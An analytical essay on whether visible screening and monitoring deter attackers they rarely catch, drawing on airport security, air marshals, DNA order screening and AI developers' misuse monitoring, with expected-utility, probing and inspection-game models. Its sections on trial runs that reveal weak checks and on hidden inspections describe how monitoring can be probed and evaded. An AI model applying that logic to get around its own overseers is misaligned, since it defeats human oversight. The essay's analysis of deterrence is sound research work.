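# Whether visible screening and monitoring deter attackers they rarely catch

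## What it means for screening to deter without catching anyone

Security screening means checking people, goods or requests before letting them through. Airport staff X-ray bags, companies that make custom DNA compare each order with the sequences of dangerous pathogens, and AI developers run software that looks for dangerous requests from users. Such checks seldom catch a serious attacker, but the people who run them often argue that would-be attackers know about the checks, expect failure or punishment, and stay away.

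Jenkins (2014) makes the usual argument in *How Do We Know If Security Measures Work Against Terrorists?* Jenkins, a terrorism researcher who sat on a White House commission on aviation security, concedes that airport staff have caught very few terrorists with a weapon or bomb. He still judges deterrence to be the most important effect of security. If it works, few people attempt an attack, so there is hardly anyone to catch. He admits that this effect is hard to measure because "it is difficult to count things that don't occur."

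The United States spent about $800 million in fiscal year 2015 on air marshals, the armed officers who ride on some passenger flights. Officials of the air marshal service named deterrence as one of its main contributions. When Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), looked for evidence, they found that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs airport screening and the marshals, had no data on the deterrent effect of any of its measures (*Aviation Security*, 2017).

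### The terms

*Screening* happens before access, as when an officer X-rays a bag at the gate. *Monitoring* happens during or after the act, as when a marshal watches the cabin or an AI developer reads through flagged conversations, and whoever does it may be able to block, ban or report. *Interception* means stopping an attempt before it succeeds, such as by finding the gun in the bag.

*Deterrence* happens before any attempt, when a would-be attacker decides not to try because of the risk or cost he expects. The historian of strategy Freedman, in his *Introduction* to a 2021 volume on deterrence, describes it as A persuading B that the likely costs of some step exceed the gains, and adds that the result depends on B's perception as much as on A's intent. Deterrence therefore depends on the *perceived detection probability*, the attacker's own estimate of the chance of getting caught, which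 can be far above or below the true chance.

Freedman traces the distinction between deterrence by denial and deterrence by punishment, which strategists still use, to Glenn Snyder's 1961 work. *Deterrence by denial* makes success look unlikely. Swan's *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity* gives the example of a car owner whose cameras and anti-theft devices send thieves towards easier cars. *Deterrence by punishment* makes the consequences look severe, as a shop does with a sign promising to prosecute shoplifters. An airport checkpoint combines the two, since an officer who finds a bomb also calls the police.

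*Coverage* is the share of routes, providers or requests that someone screens or monitors. Air marshals have low coverage. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, estimated that there were too few of them to ride on much more than 5 per cent of flights. Watch-list checks have very high coverage. The TSA told GAO that it ran all of its more than 816 million passenger records through its matching system in fiscal year 2015. But high coverage does not imply good detection, and the TSA could not measure how many listed people the system missed.

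*Displacement* is a deterred attacker's move to another target, route, time or method, such as from an airliner to a crowded restaurant. It can lead to what Morral and Jackson (2009) call risk transfer in *Understanding the Role of Deterrence in Counterterrorism Security*, a RAND paper. Risk transfer happens when successful deterrence in one place raises the danger in another, which the defender may value just as highly. The TSA's term is threat shifting, which Sherman (2024) defines in *Federal Air Marshal Service* as an adversary's response to its perception of countermeasures or procedures.

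### Three ways to be beyond interception

People who say a check "cannot intercept" an attacker may mean any of three things, and what could still deter the attacker depends on which they mean.

An attacker may pass through the check undetected, as the shoe bomber did in 2001 and the underwear bomber did in 2009. Covert testers have also carried many mock weapons past American checkpoints. But an attacker who knows that the check exists, and doesn't know whether it will miss his device, still risks being caught. How high that risk must be before he gives up (his deterrence threshold) is disputed. In the 2015 essay *Reassessing Airport Security*, the security writer Schneier thought that even a middling chance of arrest would dissuade a sane terrorist, but that a 5 per cent chance would not.

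Screening also makes attacks harder to carry out. Jenkins points out that bombers who wanted to get past the checkpoint built smaller devices from ingredients that are hard to detect, and that the shoe and underwear bombs both malfunctioned. In his view, security had pushed the plotters to trade reliability for concealment. That is a gain, but it is not deterrence in the strict sense, because both men went ahead. It deters only if the lower chance of a working bomb persuades someone else not to attack. An attacker who has learned from an insider or a successful trial run that his method gets through is no longer unsure whether he will be caught, so only the added difficulty can deter him.

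The attacker may instead take a route with no check on it. Deterrence then depends largely on whether he can tell checked routes from unchecked ones. A hijacker cannot easily tell which flights carry a marshal, so even the unguarded flights are a risk to him. If marshals rode on a random 5 per cent of flights, a plot against four aircraft at once would have about a 19 per cent chance of meeting at least one marshal (1 − 0.95⁴). The TSA does not assign marshals at random, but the example shows how sparse coverage can make a large plot riskier if the attacker cannot tell which flights are covered.

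An attacker who can see a way around screening is deterred by the extra effort and delay of taking it. The Irish Republican Army bombed London's transport system over 25 years, and Jenkins describes how security gradually pushed its bombers from busy central stations to the outskirts and remote stretches of track. The attacks continued, but against less attractive targets. GAO mentions a 2014 article in an al-Qaeda online magazine that told would-be attackers to avoid airports with a certain countermeasure. TSA officials took the article as evidence of deterrence. It is good evidence that somebody hostile had noticed the measure, but advising attackers to choose a different airport is displacement.

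Finally, nobody may recognise the attack until after the act. A buyer's DNA order may look harmless when it ships, and investigators may discover its purpose only by tracing the harm back to it. Denial cannot deter in this case, because the attempt has already succeeded. *Attribution*, the tracing of an act to a real person or group, could still deter if punishment follows, but only when attackers care what happens to them afterwards, and suicide attackers do not. Jenkins argues that a defence only a suicide attacker can beat still helps, because it requires much more commitment and so makes recruitment harder, and that very few plotters in the United States have been willing to die.

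*Deterring Terrorism*, an article in *International Security*, responds to three claims made by sceptics who doubt that punishment can deter terrorists of any sort: terrorists are irrational, they value their cause above anything a state could threaten, and nobody can find them. The article argues that each claim is either wrong or has different implications from those the sceptics draw. The third claim matters most for screening and monitoring, because good records can help a defender find attackers, though attackers can still avoid being found by using false names.

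### Why a count of catches settles nothing

The number of attackers that a check can expect to catch is a product of three quantities:

**expected catches = would-be attackers × share who try × chance of detection per attempt**

If any of the three factors is zero, the number of catches is zero. A record of zero catches could therefore mean that there were no attackers, that the check deterred all of them, or that it stopped none. The invented figures below show how little one can infer from the catch column.

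| Situation | Would-be attackers | Share who try | Chance of detection | Expected catches | Expected to get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | – | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Complete deterrence | 20 | 0% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Complete failure | 20 | 100% | 0% | 0 | 20 |
| Weak check, strong reputation | 20 | 5% | 10% | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The bottom row shows the case that defenders of visible screening have in mind. The check would detect only one attempt in ten, but attackers believe it is good, so nineteen of the twenty stay away. The one who tries has a 90 per cent chance of getting through, so the screeners will most likely record no catches.

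Larger catch counts are no easier to interpret. If 50 of 100 would-be attackers try and the check detects 10 per cent of them, it catches five and misses 45. If a better check detects 50 per cent and its reputation cuts the number who try to 10, it again catches five but misses only five. An official watching the catch count would see no change, though the number of attackers getting through had fallen from 45 to five.

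Because the count is so uninformative, people interpret it as they please. Air marshal officials told GAO that the absence of any hijacking on a US carrier since 2002 was evidence of their deterrent effect, but they had nothing specific to link the marshals to that outcome. The Air Marshal Association (2024) argued the opposite in testimony to Congress about Quiet Skies, a programme that sends marshals on missions according to rules modelled on those of border agencies. It said that, to its knowledge, no Quiet Skies mission had identified a terrorist or stopped a plot, and offered this as a reason to think the programme useless. Neither inference is sound, because both groups made assumptions about how many attacks were deterred, which nobody had measured.

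Adding the attacks that get through to those caught gives the number of attempts, and dividing catches by attempts gives the chance of detection. In aviation, successful attacks can be counted fairly reliably because a hijacking or an explosion on an airliner is hard to hide. That count rules out the "complete failure" row of the table. But the number of attempts is the number of would-be attackers multiplied by the share who try, and counts at the checkpoint can't separate the two. When there are no attempts, the chance of detection can't be calculated from these counts either.

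Jenkins and Schneier agree that very few attacks are attempted but disagree about why. Jenkins attributes much of this to a low share of potential attackers who try, though he gives some credit to the destruction of certain terrorist groups and to pressure on the states that backed them. Schneier thinks there are few attackers to begin with. He notes that covert tests had just found screeners missing 95 per cent of guns and bombs, and argues that if many terrorists had been waiting for such an opening, years of failed screening would have led to attacks. This is a strong argument against the claim that the checkpoint physically stops attackers, but a weaker one against Jenkins, who thinks attackers stay away because of what they believe about the checkpoint. The published failure rates do weaken Jenkins's position in one respect, because attackers can read them too.

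Displacement offers a way to tell whether screening deters many attackers or there are few to deter. The Cato Institute (2017) argues that if airport security were turning away large numbers of determined people, many of them would attack restaurants, offices, sporting events or the checkpoint queues instead. Yet Islamist terrorists had killed about six people a year in the United States since September 2001. This is the best indirect evidence that the pool of attackers is small, but it assumes that deterred attackers look for other targets. That assumption holds only some of the time. START (2012), a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, reviewed the research and found that some defensive measures seem to reduce terrorism while others merely displace it. Police also break up many plots against softer targets at an early stage, which keeps the toll there low for reasons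 unrelated to airports. Cato's model gives a terrorist group a one-in-50 chance of bombing an airliner and roughly a one-in-150 chance of hijacking one, and Cato expects such odds to deter most groups. Those odds reflect every layer of defence from police intelligence to armed pilots, so the checkpoint accounts for only part of the effect.

The deterrent effect of a check is the difference between the share of would-be attackers who try with the check in place and the share who would try without it, or with a cheaper one. A low share who try does not by itself show that the check deters, because people also abandon plots when they quarrel, lose interest or cannot build the bomb. In a Slate column that The American Prospect quoted with approval, Juliet Lapidos made a similar comparison for the TSA, which had never claimed to have stopped a terrorist at a checkpoint. She thought it quite probable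 that the screeners deterred plots by being there, but did not find it obvious that they prevented more attacks than the private contractors who did the job before them.

### What each kind of evidence can measure

No single count can measure this kind of deterrence, so researchers have used several methods, each of which addresses a different part of the problem.

In a formal model, assumptions about the attacker's beliefs and values determine whether he would attempt an attack. Such models can show the conditions under which a weak check might deter him. Other methods are needed to find out whether real attackers meet those conditions.

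Historical series, such as yearly counts of hijackings, record attempts before and after a change in security. They cover the attackers who matter most, but the numbers are small and other things changed at the same time. They also don't show whether the security changed what attackers believed. In a paper on perceived risk, the research firm NSI (2024) distinguishes aggregate studies, which test, for example, whether states with a death penalty have less crime, from individual-level studies, which test whether people who think punishment is more likely commit fewer crimes. The aggregate studies often assume that offenders weigh risks and rewards, without measuring what anyone believed.

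Field studies of ordinary crime can draw on many incidents. Shoplifting is common and shops keep computerised stock records, so a researcher can put up a warning sign and see whether losses fall, regardless of how many people are arrested. Online experiments show a warning to a random subset of users, which isolates its effect on the share who attempt an offence. But a shoplifter or a casual hacker has less at stake than a terrorist, and Jenkins calls crime an imperfect analogue for terrorism.

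Covert tests measure only the chance of detection. Testers are assigned to carry a mock bomb, so all of them try. GAO reports that screeners did worse when an independent contractor ran the tests than when local TSA staff ran the same tests at the same airports, so TSA's pass rates for 2015 were probably too high. Researchers at CREATE, a centre funded by the Department of Homeland Security, suggested to GAO that testers should choose their own method of attack, which would at least show which measures an attacker prefers to avoid. GAO also proposed simulations in which testers make the attacker's decisions.

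GAO later recorded that between 2018 and 2021, TSA analysts studied how changes in a measure's visibility, frequency, credibility, avoidability and predictability might affect an attacker's choices. GAO then closed its recommendation as implemented. Its account describes the studies' purpose and their use in decisions, but gives no estimate of how many attackers any measure deters.

AI developers' own records consist mostly of catches, such as banned accounts, blocked requests and cases passed to the police. Unlike airport data, they can also show what a user did after a refusal or a ban. But a developer seldom learns of the misuse its monitoring missed, because a harmful chatbot answer, unlike a bombed airliner, may never come to anyone's attention. Without a count of that misuse, a developer that catches no one can't tell whether its monitoring deterred every attacker or missed them all.

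## Models of an attacker deciding whether to try

### The expected-utility rule

Most models of deterrence start from the economics of crime. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumes that a person commits an offence when he expects more utility from it than from spending his time and resources some other way. Expected utility is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Becker attributes crime to differences in people's costs and benefits, without assuming that criminals have a special psychology. They may also calculate roughly and with poor information.

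Becker's offender keeps his gain even if a court convicts him, and pays a penalty on top. That suits tax evasion better than bombing, because an officer who finds a bomb also prevents the explosion. A version for screening needs four quantities:

- B, the value the attacker puts on a successful attack
- L, what he loses if the check catches him
- K, the cost of preparing, which he pays whatever happens
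- q, the perceived detection probability

If staying at home is worth zero to him, an attempt is worth (1 − q)B − qL − K, and he tries only if that is more than zero. Gathering the terms in q gives B − K > q(B + L), so:

**he tries only if q < (B − K) / (B + L)**

Suppose that B is 10 and K, the burden of preparation, is zero. Someone with a career, a family and his freedom to lose might put L at 990, which makes his limit 10/1,000, or 1 per cent. He stays away from a check that he expects to catch one attacker in fifty. Someone who puts L at 1 has a limit of 10/11, or 91 per cent, and will try unless he is nearly sure to fail. A check that attackers know rarely succeeds therefore deters only people with much to lose. Schneier's guess that a 5 per cent chance of arrest would not dissuade a terrorist implies, for these values of B and K, that the terrorist's L is below 190.

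If an attacker faces denial but no punishment, L is zero and his limit becomes 1 − K/B. An attacker who can try for nothing then goes ahead at any chance of success, but one who must spend half the value of the prize on preparation gives up once q reaches 50 per cent. Deterrence by denial therefore works only if the attacker must give something up to try, such as money, effort or another opportunity. If another target would bring him a net benefit of A, his limit falls to (B − K − A)/(B + L). With B at 10, L at 1, K at zero and A at 4, it drops from 91 to 55 per cent. Good alternatives make an attacker easier to turn away from any one target, though he then attacks another.

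If the attacker is certain that q is zero, he tries whenever B > K. L no longer affects his decision, so no penalty at the checkpoint can deter him, and only a later consequence could. If he thinks investigators will trace him afterwards with probability a, he tries only when B − aL > K. A chance of being traced slightly above 1 per cent is enough to stop the man with L at 990, but even the certainty of being traced would not stop the man with L at 1.

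In Becker's model, rare detection can deter if the penalty is large enough. Offenders who are neutral towards risk respond only to the product of probability and penalty, so a 1 per cent chance of a $5,000 fine deters them as well as a 50 per cent chance of a $100 fine. Catching people is expensive, so the cheapest policy would be to catch very few and punish them severely. Becker suggests that this may explain the harsh sentences and low capture rates of English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.

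But he also cites statistical work on seven felonies in the American states, in which the probability of conviction usually had a larger effect than the size of the punishment. In his model, that means offenders like risk and so respond weakly to a small chance of a severe punishment. Halving the chance of detection and doubling the penalty would then increase crime. This counts against relying on a check that seldom catches anyone, although the evidence comes from robbers and burglars, and terrorists may have different attitudes to risk.

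### A checkpoint with two levels of search

Martonosi and Barnett (2006), in *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?*, apply this kind of reasoning to a real checkpoint. American airports gave every passenger a basic search and some a more thorough one. A computer system called CAPPS picked out passengers it rated high-risk, and staff could choose others at random. In the model, C is the chance that the system rates a terrorist high-risk, and r is the share of low-risk passengers whom staff choose at random. The basic search finds the weapon with probability p₁ and the thorough search, which includes the basic one, with probability p₂. The terrorist boards with his weapon with probability:

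**(1 − C)(1 − r)(1 − p₁) + [C + (1 − C)r](1 − p₂)**

The first term covers a terrorist who gets only the basic search and passes it, and the second covers one who gets the thorough search and passes it. By this formula, picking out the right people achieves nothing if p₂ is no higher than p₁. According to Martonosi and Barnett, supporters of profiling had largely ignored this.

The terrorist compares the result with his deterrence threshold, T, the lowest chance of success at which he will attack. In *An Operations Research Approach to Aviation Security*, the doctoral thesis behind the article, Martonosi (2005) bases T on the rule that a group attacks when the value of an attack, weighted by the chance of success, exceeds its cost, weighted by the chance of failure. This is the expected-utility rule again, stated in terms of success instead of detection. With K at zero, T equals L/(B + L),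 so the man with L at 990 needs a 99 per cent chance of success and the man with L at 1 needs 9 per cent.

Because of the threshold, a small improvement in screening can have a large effect. Martonosi and Barnett guess that C is 50 per cent, p₁ is 20 per cent, p₂ is 50 per cent and r is zero, so a terrorist who tries has a 65 per cent chance of boarding. Because nobody knows T, they treat every value between 25 and 75 per cent as equally likely. This gives an 80 per cent chance that he tries and a 52 per cent chance that he tries and succeeds.

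If better screening cuts an attacker's chance of boarding from 65 to 60 per cent, the chance that he tries falls from 80 to 70 per cent, and the chance of a successful attack falls from 52 to 42 per cent. Of that ten-point drop, 3.5 points come from stopping more of the attempts that still happen, and 6.5 come from attempts that no longer happen.

The doubling depends on the assumed spread of T. The same improvement would deter nobody if every group would accept a 50 per cent chance of success, but would deter every group if all their thresholds lay between 60 and 65 per cent. Martonosi and Barnett admit that their figures are little better than guesses. They argue that T is probably well above zero, partly because terrorists have many easier targets on the ground and partly because a RAND study found that groups dread an embarrassing failure. Martonosi mentions studies of drug smuggling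 in which officers interviewed smugglers to learn what risk of capture would deter each one. Nobody has comparable interviews with terrorists, so their thresholds remain unmeasured.

On 11 September 2001, screening did not deter attackers who knew it could not stop them. CAPPS flagged six of the 19 hijackers, and staff picked three more because of problems with their travel documents, but all of them boarded. Passengers flagged by CAPPS only had their checked luggage searched, and the rules did not forbid the box cutters that the hijackers apparently used. Martonosi and Barnett say that the hijackers had made trial runs and knew the extra search did not threaten their plan. For that plot p₂ was close to zero, so even a system that flagged all 19 would not have stopped or deterred them.

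### Trial runs

*Probing* means making a harmless or low-stakes attempt to learn how a defence responds. In 2002 Chakrabarti and Strauss argued that probing would defeat any system like CAPPS. A group could send its members on ordinary flights with nothing illegal in their bags, see whom the staff pulled aside, and assign the attack to someone who had not been stopped.

Martonosi and Barnett reply that a trial run can also show a terrorist that his chances are poor. In their example, the basic search finds the weapon 20 per cent of the time and the thorough search 85 per cent. The system has a 60 per cent chance of flagging the terrorist, nobody is chosen at random, and a passenger's rating stays the same from one flight to the next. The terrorist works alone and needs at least a 25 per cent chance of success.

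If he attacks without a trial run, his chance of success is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.8, or 41 per cent, so he goes ahead. If he takes a trial flight first, he has a 60 per cent chance of being pulled aside. In that case he knows that he would face the thorough search, with only a 15 per cent chance of getting through, and he gives up. Otherwise he knows that he will get only the basic search, and he attacks with an 80 per cent chance of success. Probing therefore makes the airliner safer, because it lowers his overall chance of success to 0.4 × 0.8, or 32 per cent.

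That result depends on the threshold, as the same numbers show for other values of T.

| Lowest chance of success he will accept | Successful attack without a trial run | Successful attack after a trial run |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 41% |
| 25% | 41% | 32% |
| 50% | 0% | 32% |
| 90% | 0% | 0% |

The trial changes nothing for a terrorist who requires only a 10 per cent chance of success, because even if he is flagged his chance is 15 per cent. One who requires 50 per cent would have stayed at home without the trial, because his chance was only 41 per cent. The trial gives him a 40 per cent chance of learning that his odds are really 80 per cent, which raises the probability of a successful attack from zero to 32 per cent. Trials help the defender against fairly bold attackers but hurt him against more cautious ones, whom a weak check would otherwise have deterred.

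The 50 per cent row assumes that the trial costs nothing and that the terrorist applies his threshold only to the real attack. In Martonosi's thesis, he also applies it before the trial, sees that the whole plan has only a 32 per cent chance of success, and abandons it without taking the flight. On that assumption, she proves that a lone attacker never succeeds more often by probing. But an attacker following the expected-utility rule should take the flight if it costs him little more than a ticket. A threshold of 50 per cent means that B and L are equal, say 9 each. Attacking without a trial is then worth −1.62 to him, staying at home is worth zero, and taking the trial flight first is worth 2.16.

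The bold terrorist in the original example also gains from probing. He succeeds less often, but his chance of getting caught falls from 59 per cent to 8 per cent. The defender suffers fewer successful attacks but also makes far fewer arrests, and a terrorist who gives up after probing is still free to plan something else.

Groups do better than individuals if the system rates each member independently. On the same numbers, two members who take trial flights have a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one who passes unflagged, which raises the chance of a successful attack to 51 per cent. Five members raise it to 74 per cent. If the system identifies the members as a group and rates them all alike, five do no better than one. Martonosi notes that such a system would probably need more personal data, which raises questions of civil liberties.

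Random selection makes trial runs less informative, since staff may have pulled a passenger aside by chance. But the benefit was modest in Martonosi's model, where choosing 20 per cent of low-risk passengers at random cut the chance of a successful attack from about 38 to 31 per cent, averaged over a wide range of assumptions. Her defender follows a fixed procedure, unlike the defender in an inspection game, who anticipates the attacker's response when choosing where to look.

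### When attackers misjudge the check

Martonosi and Barnett's model assumes that terrorists know the true detection rates. Martonosi points out that they may not, and that terrorists who overestimate the screening may be deterred for that reason alone. Those who underestimate effective screening try to get through and are caught, so an effective measure kept secret can lead to many arrests without deterring anyone.

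A check that deters attackers because they overestimate it may stop deterring them once they learn how weak it is. Suppose an attacker thinks a checkpoint is equally likely to be strong, catching 90 per cent of weapons, or weak, catching 10 per cent. His q is then 50 per cent. If B is 10, L is 15 and preparation is free, his limit is 40 per cent, so he does not attack.

Now an accomplice carries a forbidden pocket knife through the checkpoint and nobody notices. Such a miss is nine times as likely at a weak checkpoint as at a strong one, so the attacker now thinks the checkpoint has only a 10 per cent chance of being strong. His q falls to 18 per cent and he goes ahead. A second unnoticed knife would lower it to 11 per cent. If officers had caught the accomplice, his q would have risen to 82 per cent.

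A strong checkpoint has a 90 per cent chance of passing this test, which improves its reputation, while a weak one has a 90 per cent chance of failing. A weak checkpoint can still pass for a strong one for years if nobody tests it, because people who don't try to get through learn nothing about it. But every successful smuggler can tell others, and published covert tests reveal the same information without any risk to the attacker.

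Real people may learn more slowly than this calculation implies. In *Deterring Terrorism*, the political scientists Trager and Zagorcheva cite the psychological finding that people hold on to an image of an opponent even when new evidence contradicts it. This could protect a bluff for a while, but it also makes a lost reputation hard to rebuild. They suggest that Osama bin Laden took the American withdrawals from Beirut and Somalia as signs of weakness, and that the United States would have struggled to correct that impression.

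### Do terrorists make this kind of calculation?

Trager and Zagorcheva answer three objections to applying any such model to terrorists.

Trager and Zagorcheva argue, against the view that terrorists are irrational, that terrorist groups usually rank their goals and choose methods that serve them, even if some individual members do not. Groups took up suicide attacks because these had worked against democracies, and they have often cooperated with partners whose beliefs they reject. Deterrence requires only that attackers become less likely to act as the risks rise, not that they calculate perfectly. The care terrorists put into preparation suggests that many of them respond to risk this way.

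The objection that terrorists are too committed to be deterred is harder to answer, and Trager and Zagorcheva call it the most serious of the three. In terms of the rule, the objection is that B is so large compared with L and K that no realistic q is high enough to deter them. Part of Trager and Zagorcheva's reply is that an attack needs many people, who are not all equally devoted. Financiers, for example, often have more to lose than the bomber.

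They also point out that an attack takes a long time to prepare. Mohammed Atta began planning and recruiting for the September 11 attacks in Hamburg as early as 1996, and the plotters then had to arrange money, visas and flying lessons. At each stage, a participant compares the risk of detection and punishment with the value of success multiplied by the chance of eventually achieving it. That chance is low at the beginning, so a smaller risk can deter him. Suppose he values success at 100 and getting caught at minus 100. If a plot at an early stage has a 10 per cent chance of working, he gives up once the risk of detection exceeds about 9 per cent. On the day of the attack, when the chance of success might be 90 per cent, the risk would have to exceed about 47 per cent to deter him.

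This is a good argument for checking early steps, such as an order for dangerous DNA, as well as the final approach to a target. Trager and Zagorcheva concede that early steps are often the hardest to detect, which offsets some of the advantage of checking them.

For groups that would risk anything for their cause, they recommend threatening the cause itself. Their main case is the Moro Islamic Liberation Front, a separatist group in the southern Philippines that had cooperated with al-Qaida. After September 2001, the American and Philippine governments threatened to put it on the American list of terrorist organisations. In November 2002 the group promised to help arrest about 100 suspected members of al-Qaida and its regional ally Jemaah Islamiah, and it later gave the Philippine army intelligence against other militants.

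By contrast, a joint military operation against the smaller Abu Sayyaf Group in 2002 killed several hundred members but left most of the leaders in place, and the group moved to another island. The comparison suggests that governments can influence even committed groups. But these governments were bargaining with organisations that had known bases and local ambitions, so the comparison is weak evidence of how an anonymous passenger would respond to a checkpoint.

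Trager and Zagorcheva accept that highly motivated terrorist groups cannot be deterred if their aims are the exact opposite of the state's. From the American point of view, they place only parts of al-Qaida in this class. Such a group may hold back while it prepares a larger attack, so a quiet period after new security measures does not necessarily mean the measures worked.

Trager and Zagorcheva dispute the claim that nobody can find terrorists, replying that states do find them when they commit enough resources and that many groups operate from known areas. A state can also set back a group's cause without finding its members, for example by restricting its fundraising or helping the government it is fighting. Less committed people also respond to an uncertain risk, as ordinary criminals do even though the police catch only some of them. Of these points, the last applies to screening, because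 a check can worry attackers with something to lose without identifying every attacker.

Trager and Zagorcheva stress that a deterrent threat includes a promise to leave the other side alone if it complies. For punishment to deter, the attacker must also believe that promise. A wanted man who expects the same prison sentence whether or not he attacks loses nothing more by getting caught, so L doesn't affect his decision and only denial can deter him.

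Some of the disagreement is about words. Trager and Zagorcheva quote a RAND study that called deterrence too limiting and too naive a concept for the war on terrorism. Yet that study, Davis and Jenkins (2002), *Deterrence and Influence in Counterterrorism*, itself recommends putting at risk what terrorists hold dear, and Martonosi and Barnett cite it on the fear of failure. Fisher (2007), in *Deterrence, Terrorism, and American Values*, objects instead that deterring the various parts of a terrorist organisation would force the United States into policies that conflict with its core values. His objection doesn't address whether deterrence works.

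### What the attacker does instead

Trager and Zagorcheva think that denial can work to some extent against every kind of group, because hardened targets reduce what terrorism can achieve. They cite the 1998 bombings of the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, which the attackers chose partly because American buildings in the Middle East were better protected. Critics say this proves that defences are futile, but Trager and Zagorcheva reply that the defences had pushed the attackers towards less valuable targets. Both descriptions fit the facts, and the attacks still harmed people in and around the two African embassies.

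Morral and Jackson divide deterrence by denial into strategic, operational and tactical kinds, which differ in what the attacker does after giving up a plan. Strategic deterrence would turn a group away from terrorism altogether. Operational deterrence might make it drop aircraft plots and plan bombings on the ground, while tactical deterrence might only send a bomber to another airport or make him wait a week. Morral and Jackson call the shift of attacks to other targets risk transfer.

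In the expected-utility rule, tactical and strategic deterrence differ in A, the value of the attacker's next best option. A single checkpoint can easily achieve tactical deterrence because another airport is nearly as good for the attacker, so a little extra risk is enough to move him. Because he can move so easily, the checkpoint achieves little overall. Strategic deterrence requires every violent option to look worse than giving up violence, and no single checkpoint can do that.

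Whether displacement counts as success depends on the definition of deterrence. Martonosi notes that the American drug-control office credited an operation with a deterrent effect if it at least forced smugglers onto a riskier or costlier route. That standard is reasonable for drugs, because higher costs reduce the trade, but it can mislead for terrorism, because an attacker's second choice may be worse for the defender than his first. Suppose a bomber prefers an airliner for its symbolic value and has a 41 per cent chance of killing 100 people, an expected toll of 41. If better screening leads him to attack a crowded station instead, where he has a 90 per cent chance of killing 50, the expected toll rises to 45.

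## Models of what the defender should show and what it should hide

The defender in Martonosi's model follows a fixed procedure while the attacker works out how to respond. A real defender can also adjust to the attacker and choose how much to tell him.

### The inspection game

In an inspection game, an inspector with limited resources checks whether the other player is obeying a rule which that player would gain by breaking. Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, lists arms control, tax audits, fare evasion and homeland security among the applications. In the simplest version, the two players choose at the same time, without seeing each other's choice.

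Suppose a violator gains 1 if he succeeds and loses 9 if he is caught. The inspector loses 1 each time she inspects, and an inspection always stops a violation. A violation she misses does 20 of damage.

| | He obeys | He violates |
|---|---|---|
| She inspects | Inspector −1, violator 0 | Inspector −1, violator −9 |
| She does not inspect | Inspector 0, violator 0 | Inspector −20, violator +1 |

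If the person being inspected always obeyed, the inspector would save money by never inspecting. He would then start violating, she would start inspecting, and he would go back to obeying. The only stable outcome is for each to choose at random, with odds that leave the other nothing to gain by changing. A pair of strategies is called a *Nash equilibrium* when neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

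The violator does equally well by violating or complying when the inspector inspects 10 per cent of the time, because 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0. This inspection rate is the limit B/(B + L) from the expected-utility rule. The inspector does equally well by inspecting or not inspecting when the violator violates 5 per cent of the time, because the expected damage of 20 × 0.05 then equals the cost of an inspection.

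The inspection rate therefore depends only on the violator's payoffs, and the violation rate only on the inspector's. If the penalty rises from 9 to 99, the inspection rate falls from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, but the violation rate stays at 5 per cent. The harsher penalty makes violators more cautious, so the inspector inspects less until violation is worth the risk again. With the penalty at 9, halving the cost of an inspection would cut violations to 2.5 per cent and leave the inspection rate at 10 per cent.

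This result differs from Becker's model, in which a harsher penalty reduces crime if the chance of detection stays the same. The result applies only to inspectors who cut back when violations become rare. An agency legally required to spend a fixed budget on inspections would not cut back.

### Committing in public

Now suppose the inspector announces that she will inspect 11 per cent of the time, and the violator believes her. A violation is worth 0.89 × 1 − 0.11 × 9 = −0.10 to him, so he obeys. Violations fall from 5 per cent to zero, and her expected loss falls from 1 to 0.11. At exactly 10 per cent he would be indifferent, so she inspects slightly more often to make sure he obeys.

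The formal case for visibility is that violations stop with hardly any extra work by the inspector, because the would-be violator knows the inspection rate and expects it to last. Game theorists call this inspector leadership. In *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, Avenhaus and Okada (1992) apply the idea to inspections that may raise false alarms and conclude that, under reasonable assumptions, the inspected party still complies.

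The promise is hard to keep because, once nobody violates, every inspection costs 1 and finds nothing, so the inspector would save money by quietly stopping. If violators expect her to stop, the announcement deters nobody. Von Stengel therefore imagines a roulette wheel that decides when to inspect, with odds that the violator can verify. A budget that pays for inspections in advance would serve a similar purpose, because she would save nothing by stopping. A manager who judged inspectors by how many violators they caught would undermine the commitment, because they would catch none if deterrence worked.

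Commitment also can't make up for a check that rarely works. Suppose an inspection detects 5 per cent of violators. Even if the inspector announces that she will inspect everyone, a violation is worth 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5, so the violator goes ahead. To deter him, the inspection rate multiplied by the detection rate must exceed 10 per cent. If inspections detect half of violators, she must inspect just over 20 per cent of the time. If they detect fewer than 10 per cent, no inspection rate is high enough and only a larger penalty would help. With 5 per cent detection, it would have to exceed 19.

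Schneier cites covert tests in which American airport checkpoints had a detection rate of about 5 per cent. Every passenger already goes through a checkpoint, so coverage cannot be increased.

Von Stengel's main model shows why an inspector might want to hide some of her inspections. She has a fixed number to spread over a longer series of periods, and the violator can count them. Even when she publicly commits to her odds of inspecting, he obeys only while she has inspections left, then violates freely.

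Suppose the inspector has one inspection for two days, with the same gain of 1 and loss of 9. By von Stengel's formula, she should inspect on the first day with probability 1/11 and otherwise save the inspection for the second. The violator obeys on the first day. If he sees her inspect that day, he violates on the second, so the chance of a violation is 1/11.

If he couldn't see her visits, she could toss a coin to choose the day. He would then face a 50 per cent risk on either day, which is five times his limit, so he would obey on both. She can publish the number of inspections and the odds as long as he can't tell whether she has any inspections left. She can hide an audit of computer records or a plain-clothes patrol from him, but not a search of his bag.

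### When the attacker may not be watching

In a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a strategy and the other responds after observing it. The solution is called a *Stackelberg equilibrium*. If an indifferent follower does what suits the leader, as is usually assumed, the leader does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium, because she could always commit to her Nash strategy. She may do much better. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) gives an example in which a player gets a payoff of 1 if both sides move at once, but 2.5 if she first commits to tossing a coin between two actions. One of those actions is worse for her whatever her opponent does, so she would never take it without the commitment.

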